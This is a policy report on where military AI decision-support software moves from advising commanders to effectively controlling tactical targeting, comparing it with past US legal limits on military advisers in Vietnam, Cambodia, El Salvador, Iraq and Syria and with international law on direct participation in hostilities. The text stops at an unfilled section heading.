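# Limits on military AI decision support: strategic advice versus tactical control

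## How military decisions are made and where AI enters

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to sort information, make predictions or recommend actions to a person who formally decides. Armed forces use such systems to search drone video, forecast an enemy's movements, propose targets and compare plans. Officials usually describe these systems as advising a human, who makes the decision. Tactical control, in this report, means actually determining which target a force attacks, when and how. (US doctrine also uses the term for a narrower kind of command relationship.) Governments had to separate advising from controlling long before AI, because human advisers also work close to the fighting. Armed forces have now added software to the existing division of labour between a commander and a staff.

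### Commander and staff

A commander holds command authority, which is the legal right to give orders to forces and the duty to answer for them. A headquarters takes in far more information than one person can read, so a staff reads it, works out options and recommends one. American headquarters divide this work broadly as described in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on choosing and attacking targets. Later editions may differ in detail. An intelligence directorate manages the collection of information and builds the case for each target. An operations directorate helps the commander run the current fighting, and a plans directorate looks further ahead. Civil affairs officers advise on protecting civilians. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, which are orders on when troops may use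 force. The land, air and sea component commanders, who serve under the joint commander, propose targets and carry out attacks.

The commander makes the decisions and may delegate target approval to a deputy or a component commander, but remains responsible for the force. An attack that carries an unusual risk to civilians or to relations with other states may need the approval of the Secretary of Defense or the President.

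Advice leaves responsibility with the commander. When US intelligence agencies check a proposed target, their reply does not restrict the commander's authority to attack it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the check serves to clarify risk and uncertainty, not to share in the risk of the strike. If an agency replies that it does not know what a building is for, the commander may still order the attack and is then responsible for the result.

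### Three levels of war

Officers sort military decisions into three levels. Strategic decisions concern whether to fight a war, for what aims, and with which forces. Operational decisions concern campaigns, such as how to end rocket fire from a region within a month. Tactical decisions concern particular engagements, such as whether to bomb one building tonight.

The levels differ more in scope than in seriousness. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want every target to have a causal link to higher-level objectives, and they warn that mistakes in targeting can also damage those objectives. A badly chosen target can kill civilians, feed enemy propaganda and weaken a coalition. A junior officer's mistake about a single building can therefore quickly become a problem for a head of government.

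### The targeting cycle, followed through one building

The targeting cycle begins with a commander's objectives, continues through finding, checking and approving targets, and ends with attack and assessment. US doctrine divides it into six phases, which may overlap or repeat. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several countries' published versions into four. In a hypothetical case, analysts suspect that the enemy stores rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town.

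International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, sets three basic duties for everyone who handles the case:

- **Distinction:** a force may attack only combatants, military objectives and civilians who are at that time taking a direct part in the fighting.
- **Proportionality:** a force may not launch an attack if the civilian harm it expects would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage it anticipates.
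- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan or order an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, must choose means that keep civilian harm low, and must call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful.

In phase one, the commander sets the objective, which in this example is to stop rocket fire on a port. The commander also issues guidance on priorities, the standard for identifying a target, and whether anyone else may validate targets or approve the final list.

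Intelligence staff do most of the work in phase two. They study the enemy's rocket supply as a system, from factory to launcher, and ask how much the warehouse matters to it and how soon the enemy could replace it. They focus on what the building does because US doctrine treats a target as something that performs a function for the adversary. NATO's definition is wider, covering any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a capability to create an effect, and the United States has entered a reservation to it. Because the warehouse might hold grain as well as rockets, the commander may ask national intelligence agencies to vet it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requesting vetting for every target because that would overwhelm the agencies. A validation board then checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.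 If it passes, it goes on the list of validated targets, or on a restricted list if an attack would be subject to a condition, such as a ban on cluster munitions. The clinic next door belongs on a separate no-strike list. Finally, the air component nominates the warehouse by proposing an attack within a set period, and the staff place it in a draft order of priority.

In phase three, specialists match weapons to the target. They work out which part of the building to hit, which weapon to use, and how many it would take. Trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to nearby civilians and their property, which helps the commander judge proportionality. Where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs of Staff forbid basing the decision to strike solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process" or on casualty figures.

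In phase four, operations and intelligence officers usually brief the commander together on the draft list, and the commander approves it, rejects it or approves it with changes. The air component then assigns aircraft and issues orders. In phase five, a unit plans the flight, and crew and controllers check that the earlier decision still holds. They may find that the rockets are gone or that families have moved in, and the mission may change or end. Otherwise, the crew releases the bomb. In phase six, analysts assess the damage to both the warehouse and the clinic and recommend whether to attack again.

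Most of this work happens before the commander sees anything. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, cite Merel Ekelhof's estimate that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work. By phase four the warehouse is one entry on a list, and other people have already decided what that entry contains.

If the warehouse was not on a target list and a drone sees men unloading rockets there, US doctrine would treat it as a case for dynamic targeting, which normally deals with the current 24 hours. Deliberate targeting, by contrast, works through planned lists. Dynamic targeting follows six quicker steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. The same general standard of diligence applies, though the staff may know less about the target when they act. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons can carry out nearly all the steps,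 after a much shorter round of approval.

Because time is short, the Joint Chiefs of Staff have the commander state priorities and acceptable risk in advance. Authority to act on the most urgent targets passes to whichever post has the best picture of the situation and a direct link to the crew. In urgent decisions, someone at a lower level therefore applies criteria that already contain much of the commander's judgement. This practice predates AI, and it makes urgent decisions the easiest to automate.

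### What the software does at each step

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace military decision-support software back to the 1970s, when it ran on elaborate decision trees. Such programs always give the same answer for the same inputs, as when one calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Machine learning instead extracts patterns from large amounts of data, and users often cannot see how an input led to an output. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the newer systems by function, into those that describe, those that predict and those that prescribe a course of action, though one product may do all three.

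AI has affected phase one least. Blanchard and Bruun judged in June 2025 that AI help with a commander's higher intent was probably still more an aspiration than a reality, although AI used in war games might shape that intent indirectly.

Phase two has changed most. For the warehouse, the work might run like this:

1. **Detection.** A computer-vision model marks trucks and long crates in hours of drone video, the task for which the Pentagon set up Project Maven. Other models transcribe and translate intercepted radio traffic.
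2. **Fusion.** A platform joins the video to satellite images, radar, acoustic sensors and social media posts. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation as a product of this type. The company claims that it also sends alerts when conditions set by the user occur, and that it answers questions in plain English.
3. **Ranking.** A model compares the warehouse with known rocket stores and gives it a place on a list of candidates. Software can score people in a similar way, by how closely their movements and contacts match those of existing suspects. Israel's Gospel reportedly nominates buildings and its Lavender individuals.

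In phase three, software can match weapons to targets. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions, purportedly trained on military doctrine and humanitarian law. Some commentators also expect AI to improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure around a target. In phase four, a program can generate and rank courses of action, and a language model can draft the briefing for the commander. In phase five, software can follow a moving target or signal that a person has arrived at a given place. In phase six, it can compare images from before and after the strike.

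The evidence for these uses is uneven. Much of it comes from company marketing, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat this marketing without scrutiny. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not independently verify the accounts they collected and warn against stating definitively at which exact stage a given system was used.

Researchers also disagree about which uses deserve most concern. Wood and colleagues distinguish tools that process intelligence from tools that nominate targets. They worry more about nomination because it lets people hand over the choice of who might live or die, and because the way a screen presents a recommendation can incline the viewer to accept it. Yet they concede in a footnote that both kinds of tool can make the same mistake with the same severity. The distinction shows where software displaces human judgement, but it is a poor guide to where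 errors begin. If a vision model labels irrigation pipes as rocket tubes, for example, an analyst who starts from that label and a program that nominates targets from it will arrive at the same warehouse.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the assumption that decision support is harmless because it only assists. Citing Israel's reported practice, they argue that these systems are now used to identify, select and nominate targets, and may constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions that carry legal weight. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly question the word "support" because it presupposes that the software strengthens the human role.

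### How decision support differs from an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once it is activated. It need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find two main differences between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. First, autonomous weapons work only in the execution phase, while decision support can appear throughout the cycle. Second, people using an autonomous weapon make a general decision in advance, such as to attack any tank inside a certain area, and the weapon picks the particular tank, whereas a decision-support system gives its output to a person who makes the particular decision.

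An autonomous weapon that mistakes a bus for a tank will attack the bus unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake causes harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Because that person is the safeguard, Blanchard and Bruun say that efforts to reduce the risk must focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard what the system produces.

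Some equipment fits both categories. The American Patriot air-defence missile has two modes that use the same hardware. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to engage it. In "auto-fire" mode, the system engages the target on its own. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a fixed division between the two categories is of doubtful use at the moment of attack, and that policymakers should look at settings, connections to weapons and the rules for authorisation. This seems right, and it also applies to software with no weapon attached, because a product's name does not determine how much its user decides.

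### Level and role are separate questions

The phrase "strategic advice versus tactical control" combines two distinctions, the level of a decision and the role that a person or program plays in it. That role can be to inform, recommend, decide or execute, and each of these can occur at any level.

| Level | Informing | Recommending | Deciding | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strategic** | Warning that a neighbour is mobilising | Ranking a blockade above an air campaign | A head of government authorises the air campaign | The defence ministry sends forces to the region |
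| **Operational** | Mapping the enemy's rocket supply | Drafting the next day's list of targets in order of priority | The joint force commander approves the list | The air component turns the list into orders |
| **Tactical** | Marking trucks beside the warehouse in drone video | Proposing an attack on this warehouse, with this bomb, tonight | The commander or a delegate approves the attack | The crew releases the bomb |

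Writers define the levels differently. Nadibaidze and colleagues treat target nomination as an operational task and reserve the tactical level for real-time help in battle, such as locating the enemy and choosing a weapon. In the table, compiling a day's target list is operational, but a proposal about one identified building is tactical because it concerns a particular engagement.

Strategic advice and tactical control are far apart in the table, and few people would confuse them. Most disputes are about the cell for tactical recommendations, where a program recommends a place, a weapon and a time, and an attack needs only a person's approval to go ahead. If the approving officer can no longer refuse, the program effectively makes the decision, even though its code hasn't changed.

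### What makes a recommendation advice

Advice is information or a recommendation that someone else has the right and the practical ability to refuse. A recommendation must meet three conditions to count as advice, because the right to refuse is one condition and the practical ability has two parts.

The officer must have the authority to reject the AI's recommendation. If standing orders require an attack on every building above a certain score, the officer only relays the decision, and whoever set the threshold makes the real choice.

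An officer who must approve or refuse forty proposed targets in an hour has ninety seconds for each. That may be enough time to notice that a grid reference falls on a clinic, but not to ask an analyst why a warehouse ranks so high and wait for the answer.

To be able to refuse a recommendation, the officer needs a basis for doubt that does not come from the recommendation itself, such as the raw video, a colleague who knows the town, or a reliable record of how often the software errs on buildings of this type. If the map, the translated intercept and the score all come from one program, their agreement is weak evidence that the recommendation is correct.

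Having a "human in the loop" means that a person must act before a force uses its weapons. This guarantees at most the right to refuse. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly say that a human in the loop does not guarantee high-quality involvement, and they report a concern that decision-makers could become "rubber stamps". The right to refuse, the time to consider advice and the grounds to doubt it are all matters of degree. An officer may have some time and weak grounds for doubt, and no agreed threshold marks where advice becomes control.

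Human advice can fail these tests too. A commander with a fleeting target and one trusted intelligence officer may have little evidence beyond that officer's word. The targeting cycle offers some protection by dividing the work: analysts build the case, a board validates it, another agency may vet it, a lawyer reviews it, and a crew checks again before weapon release. Each can catch what the others missed, so long as they do not all work from the same material. When one platform supplies the information used by the analysts, the board, the lawyer and the crew, every approval can still be given even though the reviews are no longer independent.

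## Rules that kept military advisers out of combat

A government that sends officers to advise a foreign army wants them close enough to the fighting to be useful, but usually promises its public that they will not fight. Since 1961, American presidents and legislators have tried to keep that promise by restricting what advisers do, where they go, how many there are, what weapons they carry and who must accompany them.

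Unlike the conditions for real advice set out above, these restrictions were meant to keep advisers from drawing the country into war. An American adviser has no command authority over a foreign unit, and its commander may ignore him. But Congress feared that guerrillas could shoot at an adviser, the President could send more troops to protect the others, and the country could be at war before anyone had voted on it. Most of the rules therefore limit an adviser's exposure to combat, and only a few limit his influence on how the foreign army fights.

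### A Vietnamese airman on board

On 11 October 1961, President Kennedy ordered the US Air Force's 4400th Combat Crew Training Squadron to South Vietnam. The Air Force had prepared the new unit, nicknamed "Jungle Jim" and based at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, to fight guerrillas. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Kennedy's directive gave the squadron's "initial purpose" as training Vietnamese forces, and the squadron was not to fight for the time being.

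A detachment code-named Farm Gate settled at Bien Hoa, an air base near Saigon, with 155 men and 16 aircraft in South Vietnamese markings. On 6 December, eight weeks after Kennedy's directive, the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed Farm Gate pilots to fly combat missions against the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents. The one condition, according to *This Day In History*, was that each strike aircraft carry at least one Vietnamese national for training.

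The condition officially made every bombing run a training flight, but an American still flew the aircraft, and the Vietnamese airman could satisfy the rule by sitting in the back seat. "We never trained a Vietnamese pilot," said Colonel Benjamin King, who commanded the detachment. R. Frank Futrell, who wrote the Air Force's official history of the period, thought some of the men were unsuited to teaching people from another culture. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which quotes both of them, calls the American airmen "primarily a fighting force". Some instruction did take place. *Operation FARM GATE*, from the Vietnam War Commemoration, reproduces a photograph of Americans training Vietnamese personnel at Bien Hoa in 1961, but it also describes the Vietnamese passengers as a disguise for combat missions.

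If an aircraft crashed in enemy territory, the markings and the Vietnamese airman made it possible to deny that Americans were taking a direct part in the war, as the Vietnam War Commemoration explains in *Week of September 3*. The rule helped hide Americans who were in combat but did little to keep them out of it. People outside the government could not easily check whether the crews followed it, because the Air Force dressed them in plain flight suits and kept reporters away from the base.

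In principle, the rule gave the South Vietnamese a veto over strikes, because one of their men had to be on board. But a junior airman in the back of an American bomber was in a poor position to use it.

The detachment grew to 275 men and 40 aircraft by early 1963, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which puts the number of US military advisers in Vietnam that year at 15,000. The pretence lost most of its purpose in 1965, when the United States began Rolling Thunder, an open bombing campaign against North Vietnam. The last Farm Gate aircraft left for Thailand in 1967 to support another campaign against guerrillas, this one in Laos, according to the Vietnam War Commemoration's *Week of October 5*.

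### Advisers barred from Cambodia

In the spring of 1970, President Nixon sent American troops from Vietnam into Cambodia. Senators John Sherman Cooper, a Republican, and Frank Church, a Democrat, responded with an amendment that would have cut off money for ground troops and advisers in Cambodia and Laos after 30 June. It would also have barred air operations in direct support of Cambodian forces unless Congress approved them. Nixon argued that such limits harmed the war effort and weakened his bargaining position at the Paris peace talks. The Senate passed the amendment by 58 votes to 37 after six months of debate and a seven-week filibuster, but the House rejected it by 237 to 153.

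A weaker version became law on 5 January 1971. It denied money for American ground combat troops in Cambodia and for advisers to Cambodian forces there, but it placed few limits on air operations.

The line was easy to apply because it followed a border and was enforced through a ban on spending. An official could not post an adviser to a Cambodian battalion without spending money that Congress had forbidden him to spend, so nobody needed to decide whether the adviser was "really" in combat. The law also constrained the President little, because American ground forces had already left Cambodia when it took effect. It blocked what Congress feared most, a slow build-up of soldiers on the ground, but the administration continued the war by bombing until 1973.

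### Two statutes on what advisers may do

Congress wrote a general rule in November 1973, when it passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto. In her 1982 *Memorandum Opinion and Order* in a case about El Salvador, Judge Joyce Hens Green traced the resolution's purpose to Vietnam, where a president had gradually built up a war. By the time Congress objected, so many Americans had died that legislators found it politically impossible to cut off funding. Senator Jacob Javits, a sponsor of the resolution, wanted a safeguard against "creeping involvement in future Vietnam style wars".

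According to the Justice Department's *Legal Assessment of the War Powers Resolution* (1993), the resolution requires the President to consult Congress before sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are imminent, and to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending them. He must then withdraw them within 60 to 90 days unless Congress declares war or authorises the use of force by statute.

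Section 8(c) of the War Powers Resolution can cover an officer attached to a foreign battalion, who might otherwise be exempt because no American unit has been sent anywhere. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code under *War and National Defense*, defines the "introduction" of American forces to include assigning their members to "command, coordinate, participate in the movement of, or accompany" foreign forces that are fighting or face an imminent threat of having to fight.

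The four verbs cover a wide range of conduct. Suppose that a foreign battalion is about to attack a village. An American captain commands the battalion if he gives it orders, coordinates it if he times its advance to fit an air strike, and participates in its movement if he flies its soldiers to the landing zone. He accompanies it even if he only walks beside its commander and never speaks. Teaching the same soldiers marksmanship at a barracks far from the fighting falls under none of the verbs. It is less clear whether they cover drafting next week's plan of attack in the capital, or sending intelligence from another country, as the United States has done for Ukraine.

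Section 8(c) counts these acts as sending in American forces, so that the duties to report and to withdraw can apply, but it does not forbid them. Under another part of Section 8, Americans may serve in the headquarters of high-level joint commands without further authorisation from Congress, if the commands existed before the Resolution and rest on a treaty or the United Nations Charter. The exemption is narrow, but it suggests that legislators worried less about an officer in an established allied headquarters than about one on patrol.

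The Arms Export Control Act governs sales of American weapons and military services. Section 21(c), printed in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, prohibits people who perform services sold under the Act from carrying out "any duties of a combatant nature" abroad. The ban includes training and advising that "may engage" them in combat, so a duty can violate it before any fighting occurs. Congress also required a report within 48 hours when significant hostilities or terrorist acts may endanger Americans who provide such services, and it extended that requirement to services under the Foreign Assistance Act, the main foreign aid law. It did not extend the ban in the same way, so section 21(c), on its wording, does not cover a trainer who does identical work under a grant of aid.

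Neither section contains a penalty. Both depend on the executive branch to report facts about its own conduct, and presidents have never accepted all of the War Powers Resolution. The Justice Department, for example, regards the resolution's list of when a president may use force as a nonbinding statement of congressional policy.

### Fifty-five trainers in El Salvador

In January 1981 the FMLN, an alliance of left-wing guerrillas, launched what it called a final offensive against the government of El Salvador. According to the Congressional Research Service (1983), the new Reagan administration increased aid to the government and sent about 50 advisers to train its army to fight guerrillas.

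Much of what follows comes from *El Salvador in the 1980s* (Hamilton 2015), a study for the Naval War College by Donald Hamilton, the US embassy's spokesman in El Salvador from 1982 to 1986. Hamilton admits that he writes from the viewpoint of the executive branch, which makes his account of the policy's embarrassments more persuasive than his praise of it.

The administration did not report the deployment under the War Powers Resolution. In a memorandum, the State Department justified this partly by limiting what the trainers could carry and do. It said that they were not entering hostilities and that none were imminent. The Resolution also calls for a report when forces enter a foreign country "equipped for combat", and the department replied that the trainers would carry only sidearms, to defend themselves and other Americans. To stay clear of section 8(c), it promised that they would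 not act as combat advisers or accompany Salvadoran forces in combat, on operational patrols or anywhere else that fighting was likely.

The limit on numbers had a more casual origin. As Hamilton reconstructs the exchange, a member of Congress asked at a public hearing how many men were already in the country, and officials checked with their staff and answered about 55. The administration agreed to keep to that number, and in return congressional leaders did not force a confrontation over the Resolution. Many people came to believe that the limit was law, but in July 1983 the House rejected an amendment that would have required a report under the Resolution for any increase above 55. The administration kept to the figure anyway.

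Somebody then had to decide who counted. Embassy staff worked out most of the rules and cleared them informally with Congress:

- Soldiers on temporary duty who came to train the Salvadoran forces counted.
- Defence attachés, their support staff and the Marines who guarded the embassy did not, and nor did the naval construction crews who serviced its security equipment.
- A visitor counted only if he stayed overnight.
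- The permanent staff of the military group, the embassy office that ran the training, ceased to count after a few years. Their number rose from six to twelve.
- Medical trainers ceased to count once it became clear that Salvadoran soldiers were dying because their own medics were too few and poorly trained.

These exclusions allowed far more than 55 American military personnel to be in the country without breaking the limit. Hamilton puts the peak at about 200 on any one day. The staff still took the limit seriously for the people it did count. The military group's executive officer kept a tally, and when an urgent mission was due to arrive, he sometimes ordered trainers onto that day's transport plane to Panama so that the total would not pass 55 overnight. On one day in February 1983, the country had only 37 advisers. As legislators came to trust the figures, they asked for them less often.

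The restriction on weapons held up less well. In February 1982 CNN showed five American officers carrying M-16 rifles on a visit to a bridge that the guerrillas had blown up. President Reagan ordered an investigation, and the next day the ambassador, Deane Hinton, sent home Lieutenant Colonel Harry Melander, whom he called "a first-class officer who made a mistake". The other four received reprimands. The rule seemed odd to the advisers because State Department bodyguards carried the same rifle openly and many embassy civilians kept long guns at home. By early 1983 the commander of the military group was hinting to journalists that he had an Israeli automatic weapon in his gym bag, and none of them thought it worth reporting. On 25 May 1983 an assassin killed his executive officer, Lieutenant Commander Albert Schaufelberger, at a university in San Salvador. After that the group's members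 armed themselves as they saw fit.

Newspapers also reported a rule against entering "combat zones". Hamilton says no such rule existed and doubts it could have worked, because the guerrillas had no fixed front and rocketed or strafed the embassy itself about two dozen times. The workable test was whether Americans were joining Salvadoran combat operations, and the orders on that point were clear.

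In June 1982 the *New York Times* reported that armed American advisers were at a bridge over the Lempa River, where guerrillas had attacked. The executive officer at the time hid from Hamilton that any American had fought, and admitted the lie several weeks later at his farewell party. A sergeant training Salvadoran soldiers had helped drive off an attack and had reported it properly, but the officer had told nobody. Hamilton was furious because he had misled the newspaper when he could have announced the fight as self-defence.

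In February 1983 ground fire wounded Staff Sergeant Jay Stanley in the leg during a helicopter mission. At about the same time another trainer came under fire on a separate "operational" flight. At the Lempa River, one officer had been able to keep the American side of the story to himself. This time the embassy published the facts, and the military group's commander relieved two warrant officers and a master sergeant of their duties. The embassy believed in candour, but it also had little choice, because dozens of Salvadorans knew what had happened and the country was full of foreign journalists.

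### Crockett v. Reagan

In May 1981 members of Congress, eventually 29 of them, sued President Reagan over the advisers. They argued that the advisers were in or close to hostilities, that Reagan had therefore broken the law by not reporting it, and that the deadline for withdrawing them had already passed. Another 29 members opposed the suit, arguing that Congress could vote to end the aid at any time.

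Lieutenant General Ernest Graves, who ran the Pentagon's security assistance, declared that the teams only trained Salvadorans and had never accompanied units on combat operations or helped to plan or coordinate actual operations. The plaintiffs alleged that Americans were doing these things, and described armed attacks on places where the Americans were stationed. The plaintiffs also cited a press account of a government audit, but did not produce the audit itself. According to that account, the personnel were drawing extra pay for exposure to hostile fire, and the Pentagon had reversed, for "policy reasons", a tentative ruling that all of El Salvador qualified as a hostile-fire area.

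Green dismissed the case on 4 October 1982. She called the allegations disturbing, and she rejected the government's argument that the case would interfere with the President's conduct of foreign policy. But to decide it, she would have had to determine what a few dozen soldiers were doing in various parts of a foreign country and when, if ever, they became involved in hostilities. She thought a court lacked the resources and expertise to do this, whereas Congress could investigate. She contrasted the case, which involved a small number of personnel "who apparently have suffered no casualties", with Vietnam, where it would be absurd for a judge to decline to find hostilities after 50,000 American deaths.

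She also held that the 60-day clock could not force a withdrawal unless the President had filed a report, or Congress or a court had required one. Otherwise, a court might order troops home even though most legislators had seen no need to vote on the matter. Her reading follows the structure of the law, but it lets a president who denies that there are hostilities keep the clock from starting until Congress or a court requires a report. The D.C. Circuit upheld the dismissal of *Crockett v. Reagan* in November 1983, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in June 1984. Representative Tom Campbell also failed when he sued over the bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution*.

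The judge thought the facts were hard to establish, and an officer had made this harder by hiding one of them, the fight at the Lempa River less than four months before the ruling. Stanley was wounded four months after the ruling, and Schaufelberger died in May. None of this would necessarily have changed the outcome, because a single exchange of fire in self-defence does not prove that Americans had joined the war. Still, a test that depends on facts in the field is reliable only if reports from the field are accurate.

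In the National Defense Authorization Act for 1996, Congress directed the armed services to treat El Salvador from January 1981 to February 1992 as qualifying for the Armed Forces Expeditionary Medal. That medal goes to troops who meet foreign armed opposition or face imminent hostile action, which comes close to what the State Department had denied in 1981. Legislators were honouring veterans and did not reopen the legal question, but they were willing to recognise the danger after it could no longer affect the mission.

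### Colombia, Iraq and Syria

For Colombia, Congress set the limits by statute. The law that funded Plan Colombia in 2000, a programme of aid against the drug trade, allowed up to 500 American military personnel and 300 American civilian contractors in the country to support the plan. The limit in El Salvador had covered only soldiers. The separate cap did not keep contractors safe, and in February 2003 guerrillas captured three of them after their surveillance aircraft came down and held them for more than five years. Raising the limits required a public vote in Congress, which increased them to 800 and 600 in 2004 as the aid turned more openly towards the war against the guerrillas.

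The campaign against Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of Iraq and Syria in 2014, made the other kinds of limit harder to maintain. President Obama sent up to 300 advisers to Iraq that June and said that American forces would not return to combat there. In September Congress approved aid to Syrian rebels and stated in the law that it was not authorising the introduction of American forces into hostilities.

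At first the advisers worked mainly in higher headquarters. In April 2016 Defense Secretary Ash Carter allowed them to work with Iraqi brigades and battalions, which fight much nearer the front. Two weeks later Islamic State fighters broke through Kurdish lines north of Mosul and killed Charles Keating, a Navy SEAL who had come to the aid of American advisers. In December the coalition's commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, let some advisers in the field call in air strikes without going through a strike cell in Baghdad. That change matters more here than the distance to the front, because an adviser with an Iraqi battalion could help decide which building an American aircraft hit, and when, even if he never fired his rifle.

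The War Powers Resolution did little to stop this movement. The Obama administration maintained that Congress had already authorised the campaign in 2001, when it approved force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks. If that was right, an adviser could accompany foreign troops into battle without starting the resolution's deadline. As in El Salvador, but on a larger scale, the official troop figures left out many people on temporary assignments. The Pentagon gave the number in Syria as 503 for much of 2017, then acknowledged in December that it was about 2,000.

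### Whether the rules were fictions

Critics of these rules have strong evidence. Farm Gate's commander said his unit had not trained a single pilot. In *Secret Warriors*, the journalist Frank Smyth charged that American advisers in El Salvador had taken up arms despite the limits. He called the country a laboratory in which the Pentagon was learning to run a large counterinsurgency without committing American troops. Even Hamilton calls the restriction on weapons a farce.

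But he defends the limit of 55 and says that specialists at the State and Defense departments came to see it as a blessing. Whenever an official proposed that Americans do a little more of the fighting, no one was available to do it, and the proposal was dropped without argument. The limit also gave commanders a reason to ask for the best people, including trainers who spoke Spanish. Above all, the war remained a Salvadoran one. About 200 Americans were there on the busiest days, compared with 15,000 in Vietnam in 1963, when that war was still officially an advisory effort.

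The comparison makes the rule look somewhat more effective than it was. El Salvador is a small country, and after Vietnam neither party in Washington wanted another land war. The reluctance that led to the ceiling would have restrained the government even without it. A separate Congressional Research Service brief (1983) reported a similar disagreement about the War Powers Resolution as a whole. Some observers thought it had done little to make presidents consult Congress, while others thought it effectively restrained their use of force.

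The second group has the better case on El Salvador, because the law shaped how officials ran the mission even though no one enforced it. The President never filed a report, the courts never ordered one, and the law's time limit never began to run. Officials nevertheless arranged the mission to stay outside the law's terms, had an officer count beds every evening, and sent home soldiers who broke the rules.

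The rules did much less for Salvadorans. In late 1981 the Atlacatl Battalion, which the United States had trained and equipped, massacred villagers at El Mozote. Hamilton puts the dead at about a thousand, mostly women and children, while the 1993 UN truth commission report gives a figure of more than 200. The ban on accompanying Salvadoran units kept Americans out of such operations, but it may have left them with less chance to see or restrain what those units did. Limits on advisers protect the country that sends them from a wider war, but they do not control how the army receiving the advice behaves.

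### Which lines lasted

Limits on numbers held best, because anyone with a list of names can check them without having to define "combat". They also leave room for urgent needs, since a commander who needs a radio specialist can stay under the ceiling by sending someone else to Panama for the night. But governments are constantly tempted to redefine who counts, as the exclusions in El Salvador and the figures for Syria show. A limit kept its meaning when the sending government told Congress about each exclusion, but a published total that left people out no longer showed how many people the government had sent.

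The Cambodian ban shared some of these strengths. It enforced a clear border through control of funding, and it did not rely on the judgment of officers in the field. A geographic limit suits a country that the government can stay out of entirely, but it does little to keep advisers out of combat inside a guerrilla war, because the fighting moves.

The restriction on weapons failed soonest, within about two years. It required advisers to accept danger to support an argument made in Washington, and after Schaufelberger's death nobody was willing to insist on it. The Farm Gate rule was too easy to obey. Pilots could carry a passenger on every sortie and still fight as they would have without the rule.

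Rules based on what an adviser does have lasted longest in writing. Congress has not amended section 8(c) since 1973, and the promise that advisers would not accompany Salvadoran troops took the word "accompany" from it. In the field, enforcement depended on someone reporting what an American had done and on a superior who would rather punish the act than hide it. El Salvador had a watchful press and an ambassador who could send an officer home immediately, while Bien Hoa had neither.

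Only the functional rules addressed an adviser's influence over operations, which was the hardest thing for outsiders to observe. A reporter could photograph a rifle and an embassy clerk could count trainers, but neither could easily tell whether an American captain had in effect chosen a Salvadoran colonel's next target. The plaintiffs alleged this kind of influence, Graves denied it, and Green declined to make a finding on it.

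## When support counts as taking part in a war

The American rules on advisers were promises the government made to its own legislators. International law also distinguishes helping from fighting, but for other purposes. The distinction determines whether an enemy may lawfully shoot at a civilian. It can also determine whether an enemy may treat a state's soldiers and bases as targets, or whether the state must answer for wrongs that another force committed with its help. Each question has its own legal test, and the tests can produce different results.

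### Civilians and direct participation

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". No treaty defines those words. In 2003 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes respect for the laws of war, began consulting about forty legal experts on what the words mean. In 2009 it published its own interpretation, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*. The guidance does not bind states, but lawyers commonly start from its three criteria, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation.

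The first criterion is a threshold of harm. The act must be likely to weaken a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects from attack. Tapping the telephones of the enemy's high command would be enough. Another criterion, belligerent nexus, requires that the act be designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another. The ICRC looks for this purpose in the act itself, whatever the person privately wants. A civilian whom an army forces to fight can therefore lose protection from attack. A bank robber who shoots at police in a war zone is an ordinary criminal and does not lose it. A driver who does not know that his lorry holds a remote-controlled bomb also stays protected.

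Most of the argument concerns the remaining criterion, direct causation. The ICRC requires that an act cause the harm in one step. Munitions workers, financiers and weapons scientists normally fail this test, even if the army could not fight without them, because they only build up its capacity to do harm, which someone else must then use. An unbroken chain of events between the act and the harm is not enough either. On the ICRC's reading, someone who plants a roadside bomb takes a direct part but someone who assembles it in a workshop does not, though the experts never agreed about the assembler.

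The one-step rule alone would exempt most of the people behind a modern air strike, so the ICRC also counts any act that forms an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation, if the operation directly causes the harm. In its example of a drone attack, specialists fly the aircraft and control the missiles, someone illuminates the target, other aircrews collect data, radio operators pass on orders and a commander oversees them all. All of these people take a direct part, although few of them could cause the harm by themselves.

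Distance and delay do not by themselves determine whether a civilian's support counts as direct participation. A civilian who loads bombs onto an aircraft for the next day's attack participates directly, even if the crew will choose the target in flight, but moving the same bombs from a factory to a depot for some future use is not direct participation.

### Intelligence for a particular attack

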